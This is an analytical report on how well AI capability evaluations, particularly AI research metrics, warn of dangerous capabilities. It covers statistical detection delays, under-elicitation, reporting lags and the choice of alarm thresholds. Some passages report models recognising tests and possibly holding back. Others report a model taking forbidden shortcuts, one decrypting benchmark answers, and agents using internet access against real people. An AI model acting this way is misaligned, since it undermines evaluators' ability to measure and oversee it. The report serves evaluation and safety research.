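Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of the acceleration that began in 2024, had much more data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier models' scores, predicted the next six months of scores, then added another model and repeated the process. It also chose which models to include in four ways, such as taking only record-setters or taking all the main numbered releases from three companies.

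Three of the measures showed an acceleration, whichever way Epoch AI selected the models. Across those three, two lines predicted scores best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Epoch AI based this split on a known difference between the models, so it did not have to search the scores for a bend. But several other curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

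The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This might be a real exception, because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. Or there may be too little data to show an acceleration, since only about a year of scores comes from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, so they don't establish that AI progress in biology accelerated too.

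### How long a doubling takes to show: an illustration

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, as the ECI has since late 2024. Individual models' scores scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, roughly the scatter of Epoch AI's 13 models. Seven record-setting models come out each year at even intervals. After the first 13, the index's growth doubles to 28 points a year. A real index would be less regular.

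The uncertainty of a fitted slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the scatter, tᵢ is each release date in years and t̄ is the average date. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the change in slope must be at least 2.8 times its standard error.

After three releases at the new pace, the smallest detectable change is 16.7 points a year, which is more than the true change of 14. After four releases, it falls to 10.7. The analyst therefore needs four releases, or about seven months. By then the models have progressed as much as they would have in 14 months at the old pace.

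| True change of pace | Scatter (points) | Releases a year | New releases needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 times | 2.4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

An analyst who assumes that scores can change only in slope, and never jump, would need just two or three releases to detect a change. But that analyst would mistake a one-off jump for a faster pace, and people disagree about which of the two Mythos Preview represents.

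In practice, the wait is usually longer than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that the analyst knows when the pace changed and tests for it only once. An analyst who tests again after every release, or tries many possible dates for the change, is more likely to get a false alarm and so needs stronger evidence.

### Why noise hides real connections

Random error also makes two measurements look less related than they are. The effect depends on each measurement's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

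observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_M × R_Y)

where R_M is the reliability of the AI research score and R_Y is the reliability of the outcome.

METR's intervals have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. Suppose the true horizons of the models released in one quarter also have a standard deviation of half a doubling. Half the variation in the scores is then noise, so the reliability is 0.5. If the cyber scores are equally noisy and the true correlation is 0.7, the observed correlation will average 0.35. Among models from several years, whose true horizons might have a standard deviation of two doublings, the reliability is 0.94 and the observed correlation will average 0.66.

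Comparing models of the same age removes the misleading effect of the shared upward trend, but it also gives noise more influence. The figure of 0.5 is somewhat pessimistic for METR's suite, because an error that shifts every model's horizon equally doesn't weaken a correlation.

Dividing by the same square root gives the standard correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R_M × R_Y)

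Here that is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. To estimate a suite's reliability, an analyst can split its tasks at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If that correlation is h, the full suite's reliability is about 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 0.75.

A weak observed correlation therefore doesn't prove that two skills are unrelated. In this example, the true correlation between AI research skill and cyber skill is 0.7, but an observed correlation of 0.35 across 20 models is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.69.

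The correction also widens the interval, which now runs from −0.22 to above 1, so the data fit anything from no connection to a perfect one. It raises an observed correlation of 0.04 to only 0.08. If the errors are not independent, for example because a software fault spoiled a model's results on both tests, the observed correlation may be too high even before the correction.

Noise also affects the test of whether AI research scores add anything to a general index. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so it is likely to be less noisy than a single suite with a few long tasks. When a regression includes both, the index tends to account for what they share, and the coefficient on the AI research score usually shrinks towards zero. A developer choosing what to monitor today can reasonably ignore a score that adds nothing, whether or not noise is the cause. Evaluators deciding whether to build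 a larger AI research suite need to know the cause, because more tasks would help only if it is noise.

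## Correcting for under-elicitation

Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than a model can do. It only lowers scores, so it doesn't average out over many tasks and attempts, as much of the random error does. If a hacking task takes a model 20 million tokens and the evaluator stops every attempt at 10 million, the model will fail however many times the test is repeated.

Suppose a test understates a model's ability by b, and each run adds random error with standard deviation σ. The typical error of an average over n runs is

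√(b² + σ²/n)

If the bias b is one doubling of the time horizon and the random error σ of a single run is half a doubling, the typical error is 1.12 doublings after one run and 1.00 after averaging a hundred. Error bars usually reflect only the random error, so they shrink to a tenth of their width while the result is still wrong by a factor of two.

### Why tests draw out too little

Weak tools are one cause of under-elicitation. A model that works on a task for hours produces more text than it can take in at once, and it loses track of its progress unless other software condenses the earlier work. The agents in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had a tool for this, but AISI could not say exactly how much of their success came from the tools rather than the models.

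Evaluators sometimes have to take tools away from agents. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it, until agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These controls make testing safer, but they may lower an agent's score without making it any less dangerous, because attackers still have the tools it lost.

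Outside evaluators also tend to test a model without training it further. Its developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model, could first train it on hundreds of similar tasks and get better results than the evaluator did.

Refusals also lower scores, because a test usually counts a refused task as a failed one. Evaluators normally run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that released models have, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its risk assessment on Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version. Testing only Fable 5.1 would have partly measured how well its filters work.

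### What larger budgets reveal

The best-measured cause of under-elicitation is a small computing budget, usually a cap on the tokens a model can use in one attempt. Until recently, raising the cap rarely changed the results because most models soon got stuck. AISI and the security company Irregular found that by November 2025, new models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

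AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours.

A low token cap affects long tasks most. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

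The token cap was not the only limit, however. A budget 20 times larger made the horizon only about seven times longer. If the cap had been the only limit, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, because in AISI's data the tokens a task needs rise at most in proportion to its length.

An attacker could afford these budgets. With a 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The higher capability estimate is therefore the better guide to the danger.

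Larger budgets help much less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
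| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the typical budgets were already large. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved even with a budget 625 times larger.

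McFadyen and colleagues did not test AI research, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can see whether a hack succeeded and can time the training code it is trying to speed up, but nobody can tell it midway through an open research project whether its idea is right. Telling models whether each answer was correct raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5.

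Small budgets also don't seem to explain the failures in open-ended research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model budget unspent, and those in Epoch AI's October test failed despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Tests with small budgets may therefore underestimate skill at hacking more than skill at open-ended research.

High-budget scores can also be too high. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Someone who can't recognise the correct answer would get less from the model than the headline score suggests.

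### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately doing worse than it can. In a December 2025 paper, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting such deliberate underperformance.

A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's findings from testing new models before release. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

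This doesn't imply that the model's capability scores are too low. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do. A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and even reaching that conclusion doesn't mean that the model did worse on purpose.

The finding does make it harder to rule out that Mythos 5.2 held back. Evaluators can't argue that it suspected nothing and therefore behaved normally. They also can't easily measure the effect of suspicion by comparing runs with and without it, because only about four in every 100 runs would be without it.

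Anthropic's own audits also gave little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

Recognising a test can change a model's score in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. peralice calls the result very tentative. If the grader had counted those shortcuts as successes, recognising the test would have lowered Fable 5.2's score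 and made it more accurate.

Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. An analyst can estimate how much a small budget lowers a score by raising the budget, but there is no comparable correction for test recognition.

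### Converting the gap into lost time

Let e be the share of the true time horizon that testing finds, and d the time the horizon takes to double. If e stays constant, the alarm is late by

delay = d × log₂(1/e)

Suppose testing finds half the true horizon, horizons double every four months, and a developer sets its alarm at 16 hours. When the true horizon reaches 16 hours, the test shows eight. The alarm goes off four months later, when the true horizon is 32 hours. If testing finds only a quarter of the true horizon, the alarm goes off eight months late.

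AISI's cyber figures imply a longer delay. The best models have already reached time horizons of 14 hours with the larger budget, but only about 2 hours with the smaller one. Reaching 14 hours with the smaller budget would take another 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. A developer that relied on the smaller-budget test could lose about a year of preparation.

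### False and hidden accelerations

If e stays the same, the test still gives the right growth rate. If e changes, the measured trend combines changes in the models with changes in the testing:

measured doublings = true doublings + log₂(e at the end / e at the start)

| Share of the true horizon found over a year | True doublings | Measured doublings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at one half | 3 | 3 | Correct pace, but a late alarm |
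| Rises from one quarter to one half | 3 | 4 | Progress seems a third faster than it is |
| Falls from one half to one quarter | 4 | 3 | A real acceleration disappears |

Suppose the usual pace is three doublings a year. In the second row, evaluators have improved their tools or raised their budgets, so the developer measures faster progress even though the actual pace hasn't changed. In the last row, progress has sped up by a third, but the measured pace hasn't changed.

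Keeping the token budget fixed doesn't keep e fixed, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI's cyber trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the lower cap missed a growing share of what the models could do.

Raising the cap only for new models creates the opposite error. *How good is Mythos?* doesn't fit a trend to results from AISI's cyber range, because most of the older models had fewer attempts or tokens. A trend line through those results would have shown some of the effect of more generous testing as greater capability in Mythos Preview.

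According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept its cap low so that results would be comparable, and because without the cap models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR (2026) had a similar problem with AI research. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research and development, and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

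Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to run. At AISI's highest cost per run, a billion-token attempt could cost about $1,200, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost more than $400,000 per model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising computing costs are already putting financial pressure on evaluators.

### Unequal elicitation across domains

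Under-elicitation may also be worse for other dangerous capabilities than for AI research. Developers earn money from coding and use their own models for research, so they have strong commercial reasons to draw out those skills. They have less commercial reason to find out how well a model can guide someone through growing a virus. This is an inference from incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the difference directly.

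If the argument is right, AI research measurements could seem to give early warning of other dangerous capabilities when they don't. Suppose a model's research and biology skills both reach their thresholds for concern in January and double every four months. If tests measure all of the research skill but only half of the biology skill, the research score will reach its threshold in January and the biology score in May. A developer looking back would wrongly conclude that the research score had given four months of warning.

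Some evidence supports the argument. Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude are better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. Extra attention to coding would produce this pattern, although the models may simply be better at coding. Anthropic also judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher biology threshold, so its tests may not have settled how much biological skill the model has.

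There is also evidence against it. Safety frameworks give developers a reason to test biology thoroughly even when it earns them nothing, and Anthropic used the version with looser biological safeguards for its risk tests. AISI, an outside tester, has also covered biology, along with chemistry and cyber, in research on more than 30 systems. The flat HealthBench scores suggest that larger budgets alone would not reveal much more medical skill, though medical conversations are a poor substitute for laboratory work.

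In at least one case, the bias probably ran in the opposite direction, because Anthropic had deliberately weakened Fable 5 at AI research. The simple version of the argument also doesn't fit cyber capabilities, because Anthropic sells a security product built on Mythos 5.1 and so has a commercial reason to elicit hacking skill.

An evaluator could test the argument by giving teams of specialists the same model, time and budget, and asking each team to raise the model's score in a different domain. If the biology team gained much more than the AI research team, the original biology tests had missed more of the model's ability than the original AI research tests had.

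### Checks that reveal under-elicitation

The cheapest check is to plot the score against the budget and see whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope at the cap:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

A model's score counts as flat if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its score is rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the reported 63% is only a lower limit. On AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the token cap. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

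A flat curve is less informative, because the model may have reached its limit, poor tools may be keeping it from using the extra tokens, or the model may be holding back.

Another check is to retest an old model with the new tools and budget. Suppose its horizon was 2 hours under the old method, and under the new method it is 3 hours and its successor's is 6. The published figures would show a threefold gain, but the successor's horizon is only twice as long when both models are tested the same way, and better testing accounts for the rest. Both tests of the old model must use the same version, since two versions of a model, like those of Mythos Preview, can differ in skill.

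Evaluators can also compare test results with how a company uses the model internally. METR (2026) first assessed Mythos 5.2 using Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a broader understanding of AI research automation at Anthropic. If staff regularly use a model to finish work that its test scores suggest it can't do, the tests probably understate its ability. Evaluators should check the finished work, because staff can overrate it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

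## Counting delays and setting the alarm level

An accurate score is useful as a warning only if someone who can act on it learns of it in time. If AI research scores rise six months before hacking skill does, but a government learns of the rise in scores eight months after it happens, the warning comes two months too late, however strongly the two are related.

### Five delays between an ability and a warning

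Companies usually start using a model before anyone has finished testing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners received a stronger one. Those weeks matter on the causal route because the model may already be helping to build its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic accounted for this internal use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one of the most useful dates in the assessment was the day a model became available to most employees, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

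Testing takes more time, especially when the test resembles the real danger. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which was enough to run a few evaluations that supplemented the information from Anthropic. A laboratory trial with novices takes months.

A single result also can't show that the pace of progress has changed. In the earlier example with seven record-setting models a year, an analyst needed four new releases, or about seven months, to detect that the pace had doubled.

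Reviewing the company's reasoning then adds to the delay. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May. The wait let METR also draw on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. METR also asked Anthropic to publish evidence that would change earlier than staff survey results do.

Publication adds the last delay. METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. METR had already published its wider assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, so the observations were out of date when they appeared.

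Some of these delays overlap. A company can test a model while staff use it, and a reviewer can start before the company's report is public. An analyst totaling the delays should count only the extra time each one adds.

### Why public data run later than internal data

A company can see a model's scores as soon as it has run the tests. Outsiders usually have to wait until the model is released, and some models are never released. Without Anthropic's disclosures, Model 2 would be missing from every public trend.

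Missing models can change the conclusion as well as delay it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate of about 2 times. But METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration either, so lack of access can't be the only reason people were surprised.

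Some information stays private even after an outside review. METR saw material that it could not publish, including Anthropic's forecasts of how its future models would score. The forecasts would have been especially useful as a warning because they concern models that don't exist yet. But if Anthropic is right that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, publishing them could also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

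A fixed delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If the pace of progress doubles, learning about a model four months late puts the public as far behind as an eight-month delay would have at the old pace.

### How Anthropic judged its doubling threshold

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed the AI research threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its researchers, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in a single year.

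This doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The second comparison can change the result. Suppose a company's index normally rose by 14 points a year but once rose by a sustained 16. A pace of 28 is double the normal rate but only 1.75 times the fastest one.

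On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering models up to 15 July. The public version said that AI was less than doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it than before. The private version was even less certain, with a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

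In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it filed an amendment adding that this had already happened. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes another addition in the amendment, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

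METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

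The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely error. If the 1.97 were as uncertain as METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. "Less than a factor of two" accurately described the central estimate but gave little indication of how close the decision was.

Cotra went further on 6 November, writing that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. This doesn't contradict the researchers' view in July, because she was judging the situation almost four months later.

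Anthropic then said, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and METR had also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The next day, in a second amendment to its filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, which concerns one finished model, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

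If the threshold had not been crossed by July, Anthropic may have given this warning early, which a policy that allows for expectations should permit. If it had been crossed by then, the announcement was at least 118 days late. At double the old pace, that delay covers as much progress as almost eight months did before.

Outsiders can't easily tell which. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure has changed.

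The safeguards that the threshold calls for are mostly about keeping control of AI development. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threatening behaviour by staff or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. It also aims to get better at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), which would help against misuse in biology or cyber.

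### Adding up the lead time

Let L be the number of months between a rise in an AI research measurement and the arrival of the danger. The lead time that a decision-maker actually gets is

lead time = L − (internal use + testing + trend + review + publication)

where each term is the delay from that cause, in months. The table gives examples. The public's delays for internal use, testing, review and publication are rounded from the dated cases above, and the seven months for a trend come from the earlier illustration. The other figures are assumptions.

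| Delay in months | One high score, seen inside the company | A doubled pace, seen inside the company | A doubled pace, seen by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use before testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enough models to show a trend | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Review | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Publication | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 9 | 13 |
| Lead time if L is 12 | 10.5 | 3 | −1 |
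| Lead time if L is 6 | 4.5 | −3 | −7 |

A negative lead time means the danger arrives before the warning. With a 12-month lead, the company learns of the doubled pace three months before the danger arrives, and the public learns a month after. With a six-month lead, even the company learns too late if it waits for a trend. Waiting for a trend is by far the largest delay, so publishing reports a few weeks sooner would help much less than finding evidence that doesn't depend on several new models.

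A positive lead time can still be too short, because safeguards take time to build and may not work as intended at first. Anthropic deployed its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026. A developer that needs three months to put safeguards in place has no time to spare in the second column, even when L is 12.

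On the causal route, the acceleration also shortens L itself. Suppose a danger is X months away at the old pace. If progress becomes P times as fast, the danger arrives in X/P months. If recognising the change takes D months, the warning comes before the danger only when

X > P × D

If the pace doubles, a nine-month delay means the company gets no warning of any danger that was less than 18 months away at the old pace. For the public, whose delay is 13 months, the figure is 26 months.

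In the same illustration, a milder acceleration does not lower the cut-off, because it takes longer to detect. A pace 1.5 times as fast took ten months of releases to show up. With two months for the company's other delays, D is 12 and the cut-off is again 18 months. At 1.3 times the old pace, the cut-off is about 21 months. A company that relies on recognising a change in its own trend will therefore get no warning of roughly the next year and a half's worth of progress at the old pace, whether the acceleration is large or small.

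### A model of how tests miss a threshold

So far the sum assumes that a test detects an ability as soon as evaluators run it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model of imperfect testing.

Their model puts danger on a single scale, y, and orders the tests by the level of danger they can detect. Its other inputs are the AI's true level, yₜ, the threshold, y*, and the test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how good the tests are at each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test detects. Tests never detect a level the AI hasn't reached, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

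The chance that the evaluators know the AI has crossed the threshold is

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to yₜ

If the sensitivity is the same at every level, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−r × (yₜ − y*)). On the day the AI reaches the threshold, yₜ equals y* and the chance is zero. The chance grows only as the AI moves past the threshold, because more tests can then detect this.

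The table shows how far detection lags behind when the true level of danger rises by one unit a year. The model's bias, the average gap between its estimate and the truth, levels off at 1/r. The last column gives that value in months of progress.

| Test sensitivity (r) | Months until a 50% chance of detection | Months until a 90% chance | Average underestimate, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
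| 4 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 27.6 | 12 |

The under-elicitation described earlier delays detection because it lowers sensitivity, and halving the sensitivity doubles every delay. Slow testing adds further delay. If results take three months to arrive, they describe the AI as it was three months earlier, so an evaluator with a sensitivity of 2 waits 7.2 months instead of 4.2 for an even chance of detection.

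Having no hard tests is worse than having slow ones. If the sensitivity is 2 up to half a unit above the threshold and zero beyond that, because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of detection never exceeds 63%, however capable the AI becomes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current estimate of AI's abilities and tests for more severe dangers. The nearer tests track steady progress, and the others limit how late a threshold can be detected. They also warn that competition between companies may leave too little money for good tests, or stop people from acting on the results.

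The model's main practical weakness is that nobody knows r. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r will usually be difficult to measure accurately, though comparing the relative strength of different tests may be easier. The model also uses a single scale, which is a problem for AI research measurements because an AI system can move up the scale for research without moving up the one for biology. Tests in the model never overstate a danger, so it doesn't cover false alarms.

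### Choosing the alarm level

Lowering the alarm level on a measurement gives an earlier warning. If time horizons double every four months, lowering the alarm from 16 hours to eight gives four more months of warning. How far to lower it depends on how many extra false alarms result and how much harm each one does.

Suppose an analyst has records for 100 six-month periods, and a danger arrived in 20 of them. With a high alarm level, the results might look like this. All the rates are invented.

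| | Danger arrives | Danger does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 correct warnings | 8 false alarms |
| No alarm | 8 misses | 72 quiet periods |

If the developer lowers the alarm level, correct warnings rise to 18 and misses fall to two, but false alarms rise to 32. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 60% to 36%.

The lower level prevents six misses but causes 24 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Keeping the strict safeguards in place all the time would prevent the last two misses but add another 48 unnecessary periods of restriction. That is worth doing if a miss does more than 24 times as much harm. Above that ratio, the measurement doesn't affect what the developer should do. The ratio may well be that high for a danger on the scale of a pandemic, in which case the sensible policy would be to keep the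 safeguards on until direct evidence shows that they are unnecessary.

A warning that comes too late counts as a miss. If four of the high alarm level's 12 correct warnings arrive after the danger, its useful warnings fall to eight and its misses rise to 12. Counting only whether the alarm eventually went off overstates how well it works.

An alarm's real error rates will be hard to estimate because such dangers have been so rare. Even if there had been three and the alarm had preceded each one, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Searching for the best alarm level on the same few cases makes the estimate less reliable. When Apollo searched through thresholds for scheming, it found that many of the rules that appeared reliable were ones a model could hardly break.

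### What an earlier warning costs

How much a developer loses by setting a lower alarm level depends on what it does when the alarm goes off. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause like this postpones income from new models. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in one quarter. The company also has about $895 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and a pause doesn't cancel them. A company that pauses general release may still use the models in its own research, which is where the causal route begins.

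Acting on forecasts also gains time, because a company doesn't have to wait for a trend. But the less accurate the forecast, the earlier the company has to act. Suppose it expects to cross a threshold in six months, with a standard error of four months. To have a 90% chance of acting before the crossing, it must act about 5.1 months before the expected date, which is less than a month from now. For a 95% chance, it should have acted already. In either case, its safeguards will on average be in place several months before they are needed. Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check than results, as Anthropic's November announcement shows. Publishing the forecast date and the expected size of the change would at least let people judge the forecast afterwards.

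A company can also use several indicators together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics and argues that none is good enough alone. The easier ones include AI research evaluations, staff surveys, the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on capital. Controlled comparisons of people with AI take much more effort, as do retrospective checks on whether human oversight caught the errors it should have.

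These metrics can show things that a task score can't. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI making more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-produced work also rises, which would be more worrying than either trend alone. They suggest reporting the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. This would shorten the delay for officials but not for everyone else.

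The table compares several ways of using indicators, with the same 20 dangers and 80 quiet periods as before. It assumes three indicators, each as accurate as the high-level alarm, with independent errors. It also assumes a direct test of the danger, slightly easier than the real thing, that catches 90% of the dangers about to arrive and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods.

| Rule for acting | Misses | False alarms | Rounds of direct testing |
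|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator, high level | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One indicator, low level | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Any one of three indicators | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| At least two of three indicators | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Direct test in every period | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| Low-level alarm, then a direct test | 4 | 3 | 50 |

Acting when any of the three alarms goes off gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using the single low-level alarm. Waiting until two go off removes most of the false alarms and hardly changes the number of misses.

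Combining indicators helps less when their errors are correlated, and three perfectly correlated indicators are no better than one. Staff surveys and counts of code, for example, both rise when people do more low-value work, so together they are less useful than two independent measures. Waiting for a second indicator also delays the warning. Even if the metrics of Chan and colleagues track the automation of research well, a separate argument is needed to connect that automation to capabilities in biology or hacking.

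Direct tests don't need that argument. In the illustration, testing for the danger in every period misses as few dangers as the low-level alarm, with a quarter of the false alarms. But each danger needs its own suite of tests, and direct tests cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for. Cyber tests with large budgets can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per model, and laboratory trials are slow. If the test is as hard as the danger, L is zero, and the testing and review delays make the lead time negative unless the safeguards are ready beforehand.

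The policy in the last row of the table uses an AI research alarm to decide when to run the direct tests, and only the direct tests to decide whether to restrict a model. Compared with testing in every period, this halves the testing and cuts false alarms from eight to three, but it misses about two more dangers. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much time and money the tests take. A cyber suite that finishes overnight should run on every new model. An AI research alarm would be more useful for deciding when to start an eight-week laboratory trial.
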